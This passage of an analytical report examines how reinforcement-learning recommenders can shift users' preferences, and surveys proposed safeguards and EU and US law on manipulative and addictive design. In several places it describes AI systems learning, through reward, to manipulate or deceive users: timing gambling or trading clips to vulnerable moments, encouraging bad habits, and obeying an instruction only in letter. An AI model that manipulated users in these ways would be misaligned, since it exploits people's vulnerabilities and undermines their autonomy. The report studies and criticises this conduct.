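To avoid changing a user's taste, the software can recommend a mixture of items whose effects cancel out. If the user's taste lies halfway between jazz and folk, equal amounts of each will on average leave it there. Dean and Morgenstern prove that a suitable mixture exists if the catalogue is varied enough. But this approach makes the user's taste on joining the standard for all later recommendations. A system that met this standard perfectly would prevent someone who joined as a teenager from ever outgrowing their teenage taste.

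### Asking people how they want to change

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, object that all such methods treat welcome and unwelcome changes in preference alike. A meta-preference is a preference about how one's own preferences should form or change. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but wants to like them, so as not to miss out on mushroom dishes. A feed trained on clicks would soon stop showing mushroom recipes. A path-specific objective would give no credit for the enjoyment those recipes might eventually bring, and a penalty on changes in taste would count against recommending them.

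Knowing meta-preferences would also help a service distinguish people who enjoy a programme from people who enjoy it but wish they didn't. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a service could tell users what it has inferred about their tastes, for example that they like 1970s musicals, and ask whether that is right. It could also ask permission before showing something likely to change their preferences, much as film ratings warn viewers about a film's content.

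Asking users before every video would be too disruptive, and it might still miss the problem. In the earlier example of the nurse whose feed turned her into a day trader, no single video would have seemed to need a warning. The service would have to ask her about where a whole year of videos was likely to lead her, which it would first have to predict.

Meta-preferences can change too. Ashton and Franklin say these are more stable than ordinary preferences, but admit that a recommender might change them first and then act with the user's apparent permission. If the service relies on what Alice said when she joined, it can hold her to a plan she has good reason to drop, but if it asks again after a year, its own influence may have affected her answer. Meta-preferences are better evidence than clicks, particularly about changes people are already trying to make, but they don't settle Alice's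 case.

### A budget for influence

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) accept that systems will change people and propose limits on how far and how fast. They object that unanimous improvement would probably recommend inaction in most real situations. Under their alternative, a system may pursue its estimate of a person's well-being as long as it stays within constraints, including what they call bounded influence.

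Let D(t) be the distance at time t between the preferences people have on average under the system and those they would have had on average under a baseline. The constraint has two parts:

D(0) + D(1) + … + D(T) ≤ B

D(t) ≤ δ at every time t

B is the total budget, and δ is a cap meant to limit the speed of change. Kanwal and Tran sketch the constraint without experiments and do not specify either limit or how to measure distance.

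The formulas don't fully match their description. Suppose a user's interest in day trading would stay at 20 out of 100 without the system, and the system raises it permanently to 30. If the change happens on the first day of a 30-day period, D is 10 every day and the change uses 300 points of the budget. If it happens on the 28th day, it uses 30, so a system could use less of its budget by waiting. The cap doesn't limit speed either, because D(t) measures the distance from the baseline, not the change since the day before. With δ set at 10, the system could raise the user's interest by 10 points overnight but could never raise it by 11, even gradually.

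Averaging across users can also hide changes in their preferences. If a system pushes half its users 40 points to the left politically and the other half 40 points to the right, the average doesn't move and D is zero, so the system has polarized everybody without using any of its budget. Engineers could probably fix these faults by measuring each person's distance separately, counting a lasting change only once, and limiting the change from one day to the next.

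Even a repaired budget would treat a move towards gambling the same as an equally large move towards chess. Kanwal and Tran's other constraints might distinguish the two. One requires that the system doesn't increase factual errors in the beliefs that influence people's preferences. Another requires that people approve, at the end, of what happened. Alone, this constraint would have the same weakness as final reward, but the budget limits how much the system can do to produce that approval.

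### The disputed baseline

These proposals all depend on an estimate of how people would have developed without the system's influence. The path-specific method uses it to calculate scores, and the budget uses it to measure distance. Dean and Morgenstern's method in effect assumes that people would have stayed the same. A service that asks permission for a change has to distinguish the changes it would cause from those that would happen anyway.

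Carroll and colleagues list several comparisons that researchers have used. The commonest is a feed with the newest posts first, and others include random recommendations, a different recommender and no platform at all. The choice matters a good deal. Suppose a woman's interest in politics is 30 out of 100 when she joins a service and 50 a year later, and that researchers somehow know what would have happened otherwise:

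| Comparison | Her interest after a year | Change attributed to the feed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Her interest on joining | 30 | 20 |
| Newest posts first | 45 | 5 |
| Random posts | 20 | 30 |
| No such service | 35 | 15 |

If the law allowed a change of up to 10 points, this feed would be legal under one comparison and illegal under the other three.

None of the comparisons is neutral. Using her interest when she joined doesn't account for how people change anyway, especially when they are young or there is an election. An algorithm may have led her to follow the accounts that appear in a newest-first feed, as it did for many people in the experiment on X. A feed of random posts has effects of its own, and hardly anyone would choose it. Without the service, she might have watched television, which also influences people, or lost touch with friends who still used the service.

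Even in the simplest models, it can be hard to define what counts as doing nothing. In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues defined it as showing news, because a feed based on users' votes would probably show news by default, but they call this choice somewhat arbitrary. Doing nothing is even harder to define for a chatbot, because it has to say something, and silence would also affect a person who had asked for help.

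A randomized trial can estimate how a group would have developed under a particular alternative, but not how any one person would have. Choosing the right alternative is partly a moral question, which a trial can't settle. Kanwal and Tran point out that no intervention is a poor standard of comparison when someone's existing path includes addiction or discrimination. For example, a woman whom other people have always steered towards care work would probably still want it if a job site did nothing to influence her. Using her expected development as the standard would therefore protect an adaptive preference.

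A company could still use several baselines. If a feed moves people far from all of them, the company has good reason to investigate. If the baselines give different results, the company would have to explain its choice. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the right baseline depends on the setting; a teaching program, for instance, might be compared with a human tutor.

### Helping people discover what they like

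People often need exposure to learn what they enjoy, although this report has so far mostly treated it as a threat. Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026), in *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried it?*, modelled a consumer who has fixed tastes but doesn't know them. Each time she tries something, she compares how much she enjoyed it with how much she expected to, and revises her estimates of her tastes.

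What a viewer learns about her own preferences depends on how a service combines her experiences. Suppose she rates her liking for cooking at 6 and for travel at 4, but the true values are 4 and 6. If the service shows her only programmes about cooking abroad, with equal amounts of each, she expects 10 and on average gets 10, so she has no reason to correct either mistake. A programme about cooking alone would give her an average of 4 instead of the 6 she expected, and she would begin to learn that she likes cooking less than she thought.

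More experience therefore doesn't always mean more self-knowledge. Della Lena and colleagues show that a company can slow people's learning about their own tastes without knowing those tastes. It does this by offering combinations dominated by what people already consume most, as popularity-driven recommendations do. It can speed up learning by offering separately things people usually encounter together. If the company knows a consumer's tastes and her mistakes about them, it can design combinations that preserve those mistakes while she keeps buying.

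This is a good argument for deliberate variety and against any objective that treats influence as bad in itself. A man who has heard opera only in films about murder might be glad if a service played him some outside that context. A system that had to leave his development unchanged couldn't do this. The exploration built into reinforcement learning might not do it either, because it is meant to find which items earn reward, and the software may learn that opera gets few clicks long before he has heard enough to judge it.

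The weak point is the assumption that tastes are fixed. If they are, exposure only gives people information, and the company can't create new tastes. But if tastes also grow with exposure, as Dean and Morgenstern assume, a man who enjoys opera after twenty recommendations may have discovered a taste or acquired one. Most people probably do some of both, and the company can't tell from his viewing record how much he did of each.

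How a service recommends new things helps show whether it is helping people find out what they like or building a habit. Someone who is finding out what they like needs a few good samples of many different things, and less help as they learn. A service designed to build a habit would do better to offer many samples of one thing, and would have no reason to stop. A music service could offer ten unfamiliar styles over a month, tell listeners it was doing so, and then recommend more of a style only if the listener asked for it or sought it out. Some people would still acquire tastes they wouldn't otherwise have had, but they would have compared several styles before the service began to reinforce any of them.

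## Consent, user controls and the law

A listener who agrees to let a music service broaden her taste has little reason to complain later that it influenced her. Asking permission for reinforcement learning is harder, because neither the user nor the company can predict what the software will learn to do.

### Agreeing to something nobody can predict

The EU's main data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied since 2018. Consent under it must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and people must be able to withdraw it as easily as they gave it. When the nurse whose feed turned her into a day trader joined, the company could have told her honestly that its software picked videos to keep her watching, but not that it would show her trading videos after bad shifts, because nobody knew that this would work. If consent had to name the strategy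 to count as "specific", nobody could validly consent to reinforcement learning.

That standard seems too strict. Patients join randomized trials without knowing which treatment they will get. Their consent is still valid, because the trial's protocol lists the treatments and the researchers have to watch for harm. Similarly, participants in the Fitbit trial knew the goal, and the software had only 12 actions to choose from. People can agree to an unpredictable process if someone has limited what it may do to them.

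Valid consent to a feed would probably require the company to tell people what it rewards the software for, over what period, and what it has forbidden the software to do. The company would then have to monitor what the software learned. If it found after six months that the nurse was getting trading videos mostly when she was miserable, it would have to tell her and ask whether to continue. By then the feed might have affected her answer, so limits set at the start would still matter. She would also need a usable version of the service if she refused, because otherwise she might agree only to avoid losing touch with her friends.

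Scrolling or swiping is not clear consent to data processing, according to the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection regulators. Greene and colleagues, who cite this view, compare implicit feedback such as scrolling to a blink rather than a wink, because people often produce it without meaning anything by it.

### What data protection law leaves open

The GDPR regulates what companies do with personal data, but Greene and colleagues argue that it deals poorly with reinforcement learning. Exploration is unpredictable, which is hard to reconcile with the rule that a company must say in advance why it is collecting data. Companies can also pass old records to another firm for training, which makes it hard to trace how a click from three years ago affects what people see today.

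The conflict over exploration may be less serious than this suggests, because the law requires a company to name its purpose, not to list every action it will take. The purpose "finding out which notifications you open", for example, covers random tests. A bigger weakness is that a company can name a purpose broad enough to cover almost anything. Greene and colleagues give the example of consent to improving the algorithm. The algorithm "improves" when it earns more reward, which it may do by learning to deceive people more effectively.

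The GDPR also lets people ask for human review of some automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. This can work for a loan refusal, because a bank employee can reopen the file. Greene and colleagues warn that when software keeps learning from live users, people may be able to examine its decisions only after the harm is done. What a user would appeal against is also unclear. No single trading video had a significant effect on the nurse, so she would have had to contest a year of them.

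Companies must assess the risks of some kinds of data processing beforehand, but they don't have to publish the assessment, so users can't consult it when deciding whether to consent. Greene and colleagues also question whether sequences of interactions count as personal data at all, because if they don't, people have no right to see or delete them. This is probably their weakest objection, since a service has to link those interactions to someone's account to personalize their feed.

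Consent is only one of the legal grounds for using personal data. Another is "legitimate interest", which applies when a company needs the data for a proper business reason that users' rights don't outweigh. Greene and colleagues think companies might use this ground to justify exploration and the stockpiling of old records. In July 2023, the EU's Court of Justice narrowed it in a case about Meta, ruling that the company's interest in funding its service through personalized advertising did not outweigh the rights of users who had not consented. The court also doubted that a social network needs to personalize content to provide its service. The ruling makes consent more important, but doesn't make meaningful consent easier to give.

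A company can comply fully with the GDPR and still train a feed to keep people up late. The law limits the data that the software may learn from, but it doesn't regulate the reward that the software is trained to maximize.

### Controls that users have to operate

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling. Many people don't use such options, and most participants in the experiment on X hadn't either. Because the algorithmic feed was the default, this doesn't prove that they preferred it.

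Switching off profiling is also an all-or-nothing choice. Someone who likes personalized cooking videos but wants no gambling clips after midnight has to keep both or give up both. A chronological feed can contain more untrustworthy content, as it did on Facebook and Instagram, and it still includes posts from accounts that people followed under the algorithm's influence.

A "not interested" button is more precise, but it may not do much. In *Does This Button Work?* (2022), the Mozilla Foundation reported on more than 20,000 volunteers who had installed a browser extension that tested YouTube's controls. The researchers compared how often people got videos similar to ones they had rejected, with and without the extension sending YouTube a particular kind of feedback:

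| Control | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
| --- | --- |
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

YouTube replied that it deliberately doesn't let these buttons block whole topics, because blocking them could create echo chambers. This policy is reasonable for news, but less so for someone trying to avoid dieting videos. YouTube may have changed the controls since 2022.

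Evidence suggests that the design of a time limit affects how much it reduces use. In 2024, NPR reported on internal TikTok documents revealed in a lawsuit by Kentucky. TikTok had tested a tool that prompted teenagers after an hour of use, and their average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107. In Allcott and colleagues' experiment, limits that adults chose for themselves cut use by 22 minutes a day. Those limits were hard to override, while the teenagers in TikTok's test could enter a passcode and keep watching.

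Plain-language instructions could give a service information that clicks can't. The nurse could write "no trading videos after night shifts", which states both what she wants and when she expects to act against it. In December 2025, Instagram began letting American users see and edit the topics its software used to choose short videos for them. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*, a law firm's briefing, describes EU guidance that asks platforms to prioritise children's explicit signals over behavioural ones. But if the software is still rewarded for watch time, it may follow the nurse's instruction and show her a substitute, such as videos about cryptocurrency. A company could check for this by asking users a month later whether the instruction had worked.

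### Resisting a feed on purpose

Users can also resist a feed by ignoring some of what it recommends. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, modelled people who click less when they notice that their opinions have moved. An opinion is a number between −1 and 1. After each recommendation, it becomes a weighted average of the person's original opinion, current influences and, if they clicked, the recommended content. For a user with no social network, one possible set of weights gives:

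After a click: next opinion = 0.4 × original + 0.3 × current + 0.3 × recommended

After a skip: next opinion = 0.57 × original + 0.43 × current

Suppose a man's opinion starts at 0 and the feed always recommends content at 1. If he clicks every time, his opinion moves to 0.30, then 0.39, and settles at about 0.43. If he then skips three recommendations, it falls to about 0.03.

In the paper's "adaptive" policy, the user sets a limit on how far their opinion may drift and becomes less likely to click each time their opinion passes it. Suppose the man's limit is 0.2 and he halves his chance of clicking each time. Every click takes him past the limit, so after five clicks he has a 3% chance of clicking on the next recommendation. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh prove that the chance of clicking falls towards zero if the recommendations and the opinions of the user's friends are far enough from the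 user's original view. The man therefore protects his opinion mainly by no longer clicking, and under this policy his chance of clicking never recovers, even after his opinion returns to within the limit.

Resistance is probably harder than the model suggests. The model assumes that people are drawn back to their original opinions and can measure how far they have drifted, but most people in the experiment with hostile posts noticed no effect. Even in the model, one person can only do so much, because friends who keep clicking can pass on the feed's influence. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh cite surveys in which people reported choosing content strategically, but their own results come from proofs and simulations.

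### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

The EU's AI Act has prohibited certain manipulative systems since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. The law firm Osborne Clarke identifies the relevant provisions as Article 5(1)(a) and (b). Article 5(1)(a) applies only if all of its requirements are met. The case of the man whose feed showed him slot-machine wins after midnight is a useful test of those requirements, because nobody at the company chose the clips or knew about the pattern.

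| What Article 5(1)(a) requires | The gambling feed |
| --- | --- |
| A subliminal technique, or a purposefully manipulative or deceptive one | Arguable, because the software learned the timing and nobody chose it |
| The aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour by appreciably impairing an informed decision | Plausible, because he saw hundreds of wins and almost no losses |
| A decision the person would not otherwise have taken | Hard to prove for one man |
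| Significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it | Likely if he loses his savings, doubtful if he loses an hour's sleep |

The provision also covers systems that have the *effect* of distorting behaviour, although the word "purposefully" seems to exclude strategies that nobody intended. Under the Act's preamble, the company need not have intended harm. In its guidelines of February 2025, the Commission took the view that a system can fall under the ban even if it learned to manipulate by itself, for instance because manipulation earned high scores in reinforcement learning from human feedback. The experiment in which a chatbot learned to encourage simulated users' bad habits is an example of such learning. The guidelines do not bind courts, but they make it harder for a company to argue in its defence that nobody asked for the behaviour.

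Causation is probably the bigger obstacle. A regulator would have to show that the man wouldn't have opened a casino account anyway. The company could test whether such clips lead people in general to gamble by withholding them from a random group and comparing the two groups' gambling, but it would still have to guess whether they led him to. Harm can accumulate under the Act, so many small losses could count together. But someone would have to trace those losses to one system, which is hard when most people use more than one app in an evening.

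Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if they distort behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The ban applies even if the system uses no manipulative technique. The Commission's guidelines give the example of a game that studies individual children and gives them unpredictable, personalized rewards so that they play compulsively. An RL system trained with the wrong reward could behave in much the same way. Loneliness isn't a listed vulnerability, so an adult who is lonely but not otherwise vulnerable may have to rely on Article 5(1)(a).

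### The Commission's findings against TikTok

The Digital Services Act instead requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their services create and take reasonable steps to reduce them, so a regulator doesn't have to prove that a service manipulated a particular person. On 6 February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had broken this law. Its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) lists infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the "highly personalised recommender system" among the addictive features. The Commission thought that TikTok had not adequately assessed how these features could harm users' physical and mental wellbeing.

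The Commission claimed that the constant flow of content puts users' brains into "autopilot mode", and TikTok could face a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover (Tamsut, *EU says TikTok's 'addictive design' harms children*, 2026). The consumer organization BEUC welcomed the conclusion that screen-time tools and parental controls were not reducing harm effectively (*Commission’s preliminary findings against TikTok under the DSA*, 2026). The 1.5-minute reduction in TikTok's own test fits that conclusion.

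The Commission suggested that TikTok disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective breaks, including at night, and adapt its recommender, according to PPC Land's *Brussels targets TikTok's scroll trap with landmark DSA case*. TikTok called the findings "a categorically false and entirely meritless depiction of our platform". It had been more specific when the Commission consulted on new consumer law. *TikTok and the Digital Fairness Act*, a summary of the company's position, says TikTok argued that the science of digital addiction is still developing and that screen time alone is a poor proxy for harm. The point about screen time is reasonable, since an hour of woodworking lessons may be well spent, but it doesn't justify optimizing for time spent.

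The Commission's second set of preliminary findings, issued on 6 November 2026, concerned the recommender itself. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the more a person interacts with one kind of video, the more videos of that kind TikTok recommends. The Commission thinks this can harm people's mental health when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image, especially if the viewers are minors or vulnerable adults. It objected to how TikTok had assessed this "rabbit hole" risk and to what TikTok had done about it.

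The November findings bear more directly on autonomy than the February ones, because a user can turn off autoplay and still get a feed that keeps showing sad videos to someone who watches them. The findings would hold whether or not the software uses reinforcement learning, since a simple rule that repeats whatever gets a response would have the same effect. They would also hold if TikTok hadn't changed anyone's preferences, because when a sad teenager watches sad videos, the software may only be exploiting a mood she already had.

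Both sets of findings are preliminary, so TikTok can still contest them or offer changes. The Commission opened its investigation in February 2024, almost two years before it issued the first set. EPC's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* criticizes such delays, arguing that new manipulative features appear faster than regulators can prove a case. Delay is a particular problem with software that keeps learning, because the software may have changed since regulators examined it.

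### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act*, a consumer law that would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices. According to its explanatory memorandum, the old rules predate "the data and attention economy", and the new ones would cover addictive design, unfair personalization and manipulative interfaces. The European Parliament and the member states' governments can still change the proposal.

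Consumer law protects people's "transactional decisions", a term that suggests purchases. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the proposal would clarify that continuing to use a service is such a decision. The law could then count a feed's treatment of a user who scrolls until two in the morning as unfair, even if he never spends any money.

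Article 17 covers addictive features. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) lists autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and certain interactions with AI among the article's examples, and says companies would mostly have to let users turn such features off. According to *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026), the article would apply to features "designed, or reasonably foreseen," to encourage compulsive use. The words "reasonably foreseen" largely avoid the dispute over intention, because a company that rewards software for watch time can foresee that the software may learn to encourage compulsive watching, even if it can't foresee how.

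It is less clear whether a learned strategy counts as a feature. A company can add a switch for autoplay, but a tendency to show trading videos after bad shifts is spread across a neural network, and the company may not know it exists. If the whole personalized ranking counts as a feature, turning it off would do much the same as choosing the DSA's version without profiling. If it doesn't, users could stop the next video from starting automatically, but the software would still choose it to keep them watching.

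Article 10 might fill part of this gap. *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) quotes it as barring companies from designing, organizing or operating interfaces in a manner "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". This wording requires neither intention nor significant harm, so its threshold is lower than the AI Act's. It also covers every trader with an online interface, while the similar DSA rule covers only platforms. But courts would have to decide whether a sequence of recommendations is part of operating an interface, and what "manipulate" means, which philosophers have not agreed on.

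The rules on personalization are narrower. Article 12 would ban advertising based on profiling if the company knows with reasonable certainty that the person is a minor, or if it uses especially sensitive data such as health records. According to the blog, Article 12 leaves out a broader ban, favoured in the Commission's impact assessment, on personalized advertising that exploits vulnerabilities. Article 12 might therefore not cover a casino advertisement timed to reach a lonely man when he is most vulnerable, if the software relied only on his clicks and the time of day.

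The proposal's broader definition of vulnerability might help somewhat, as it includes any circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that vulnerability can come from someone's situation as well as from age or disability. Domínguez de Olazábal points out that tiredness or loneliness can change how people respond to commercial pressure. These states may not be grave enough to meet the test, yet adaptive software is good at exploiting temporary states like them.

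The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover, and the rules would apply a year after the law came into force. Fernandes and Palumbo note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (1 December 2026) that this proposal and the KIDS Act, a separate proposal to protect children online, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

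### American verdicts and state laws

In the United States, much of the pressure on platforms has come from lawsuits and state laws about children. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who said she became addicted to their services as a child, and awarded her $6 million. Her lawyers focused on the design of the products because American law largely protects platforms from liability for what users post. The verdict concerned the products as a whole, so it doesn't show how much harm came from personalized ranking.

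New York and California passed laws in 2024 that restrict "addictive feeds" for minors. Both define these broadly as feeds that select posts using information about the user or their device, and both require a parent's consent before a platform can show one to a minor. Both exempt posts that a user has specifically asked for. The laws therefore make roughly the same distinction as Greene and colleagues, between what people ask for and what software infers from their behaviour. In September 2025, a federal appeals court let most of California's law stand but blocked a rule that would have hidden like counts from minors by default.

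### Who should do the work

Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights (EDRi), thinks the Digital Fairness Act leaves too much to users. Companies test their designs on millions of people, while each user has to find the right setting alone. The likely result is that, as with cookie banners, people get so tired of choosing that they blame the law. EDRi's *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026) had argued that features encouraging people to spend time or money should be off by default. The Commission considered and rejected a default of this kind, partly because it might disrupt business models and consumers' experience.

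In the Commission's consultation, 58% of those who supported EU action on addictive design wanted such features to be opt-in. Agence Europe's *European citizens want Commission to take stronger action* reports that 72% of respondents wanted new binding rules. People who answer a consultation on digital fairness are more worried about the subject than most people, so these figures don't show what the average user wants.

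Suppose 60 of every 100 users would choose autoplay if asked, 40 would refuse it, and only one in ten ever changes a setting. If autoplay is on by default, 36 people have a setting they would reject. If it is off by default, 54 do, which seems to support the Commission. But people are more likely to notice that a feature they like is missing than to notice one that keeps them from thinking about stopping. The company also has an incentive to remind them that they can turn autoplay on. If half of the 60 turned it on, only 30 people would have the wrong setting. The company could also respect both groups by asking each new user to choose, with neither answer preselected.

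The objection that regulators would be replacing users' judgement with their own is weak against a default that anyone can change in a few seconds, and weaker for young children, whose parents already make many such choices for them. It is stronger against rules about what people may see. The Commission's findings on rabbit holes concern videos about sadness and isolation, but a widow may find comfort in watching one video about grief after another. If TikTok limited such videos for every adult, it would override her choice in order to protect others.

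Defaults and off switches can't stop strategies that nobody has discovered. Users can't refuse what they don't know about, so the company has to look for these strategies, and regulators need enough access to check. Regulators could do this without deciding which topics are good for people. For example, a regulator could require TikTok to find users who get long runs of similar videos, ask a random sample of them whether they want this to continue, and vary the feed for those who don't. People in a very low mood may judge this poorly, so the company should ask them again at a better time of day.
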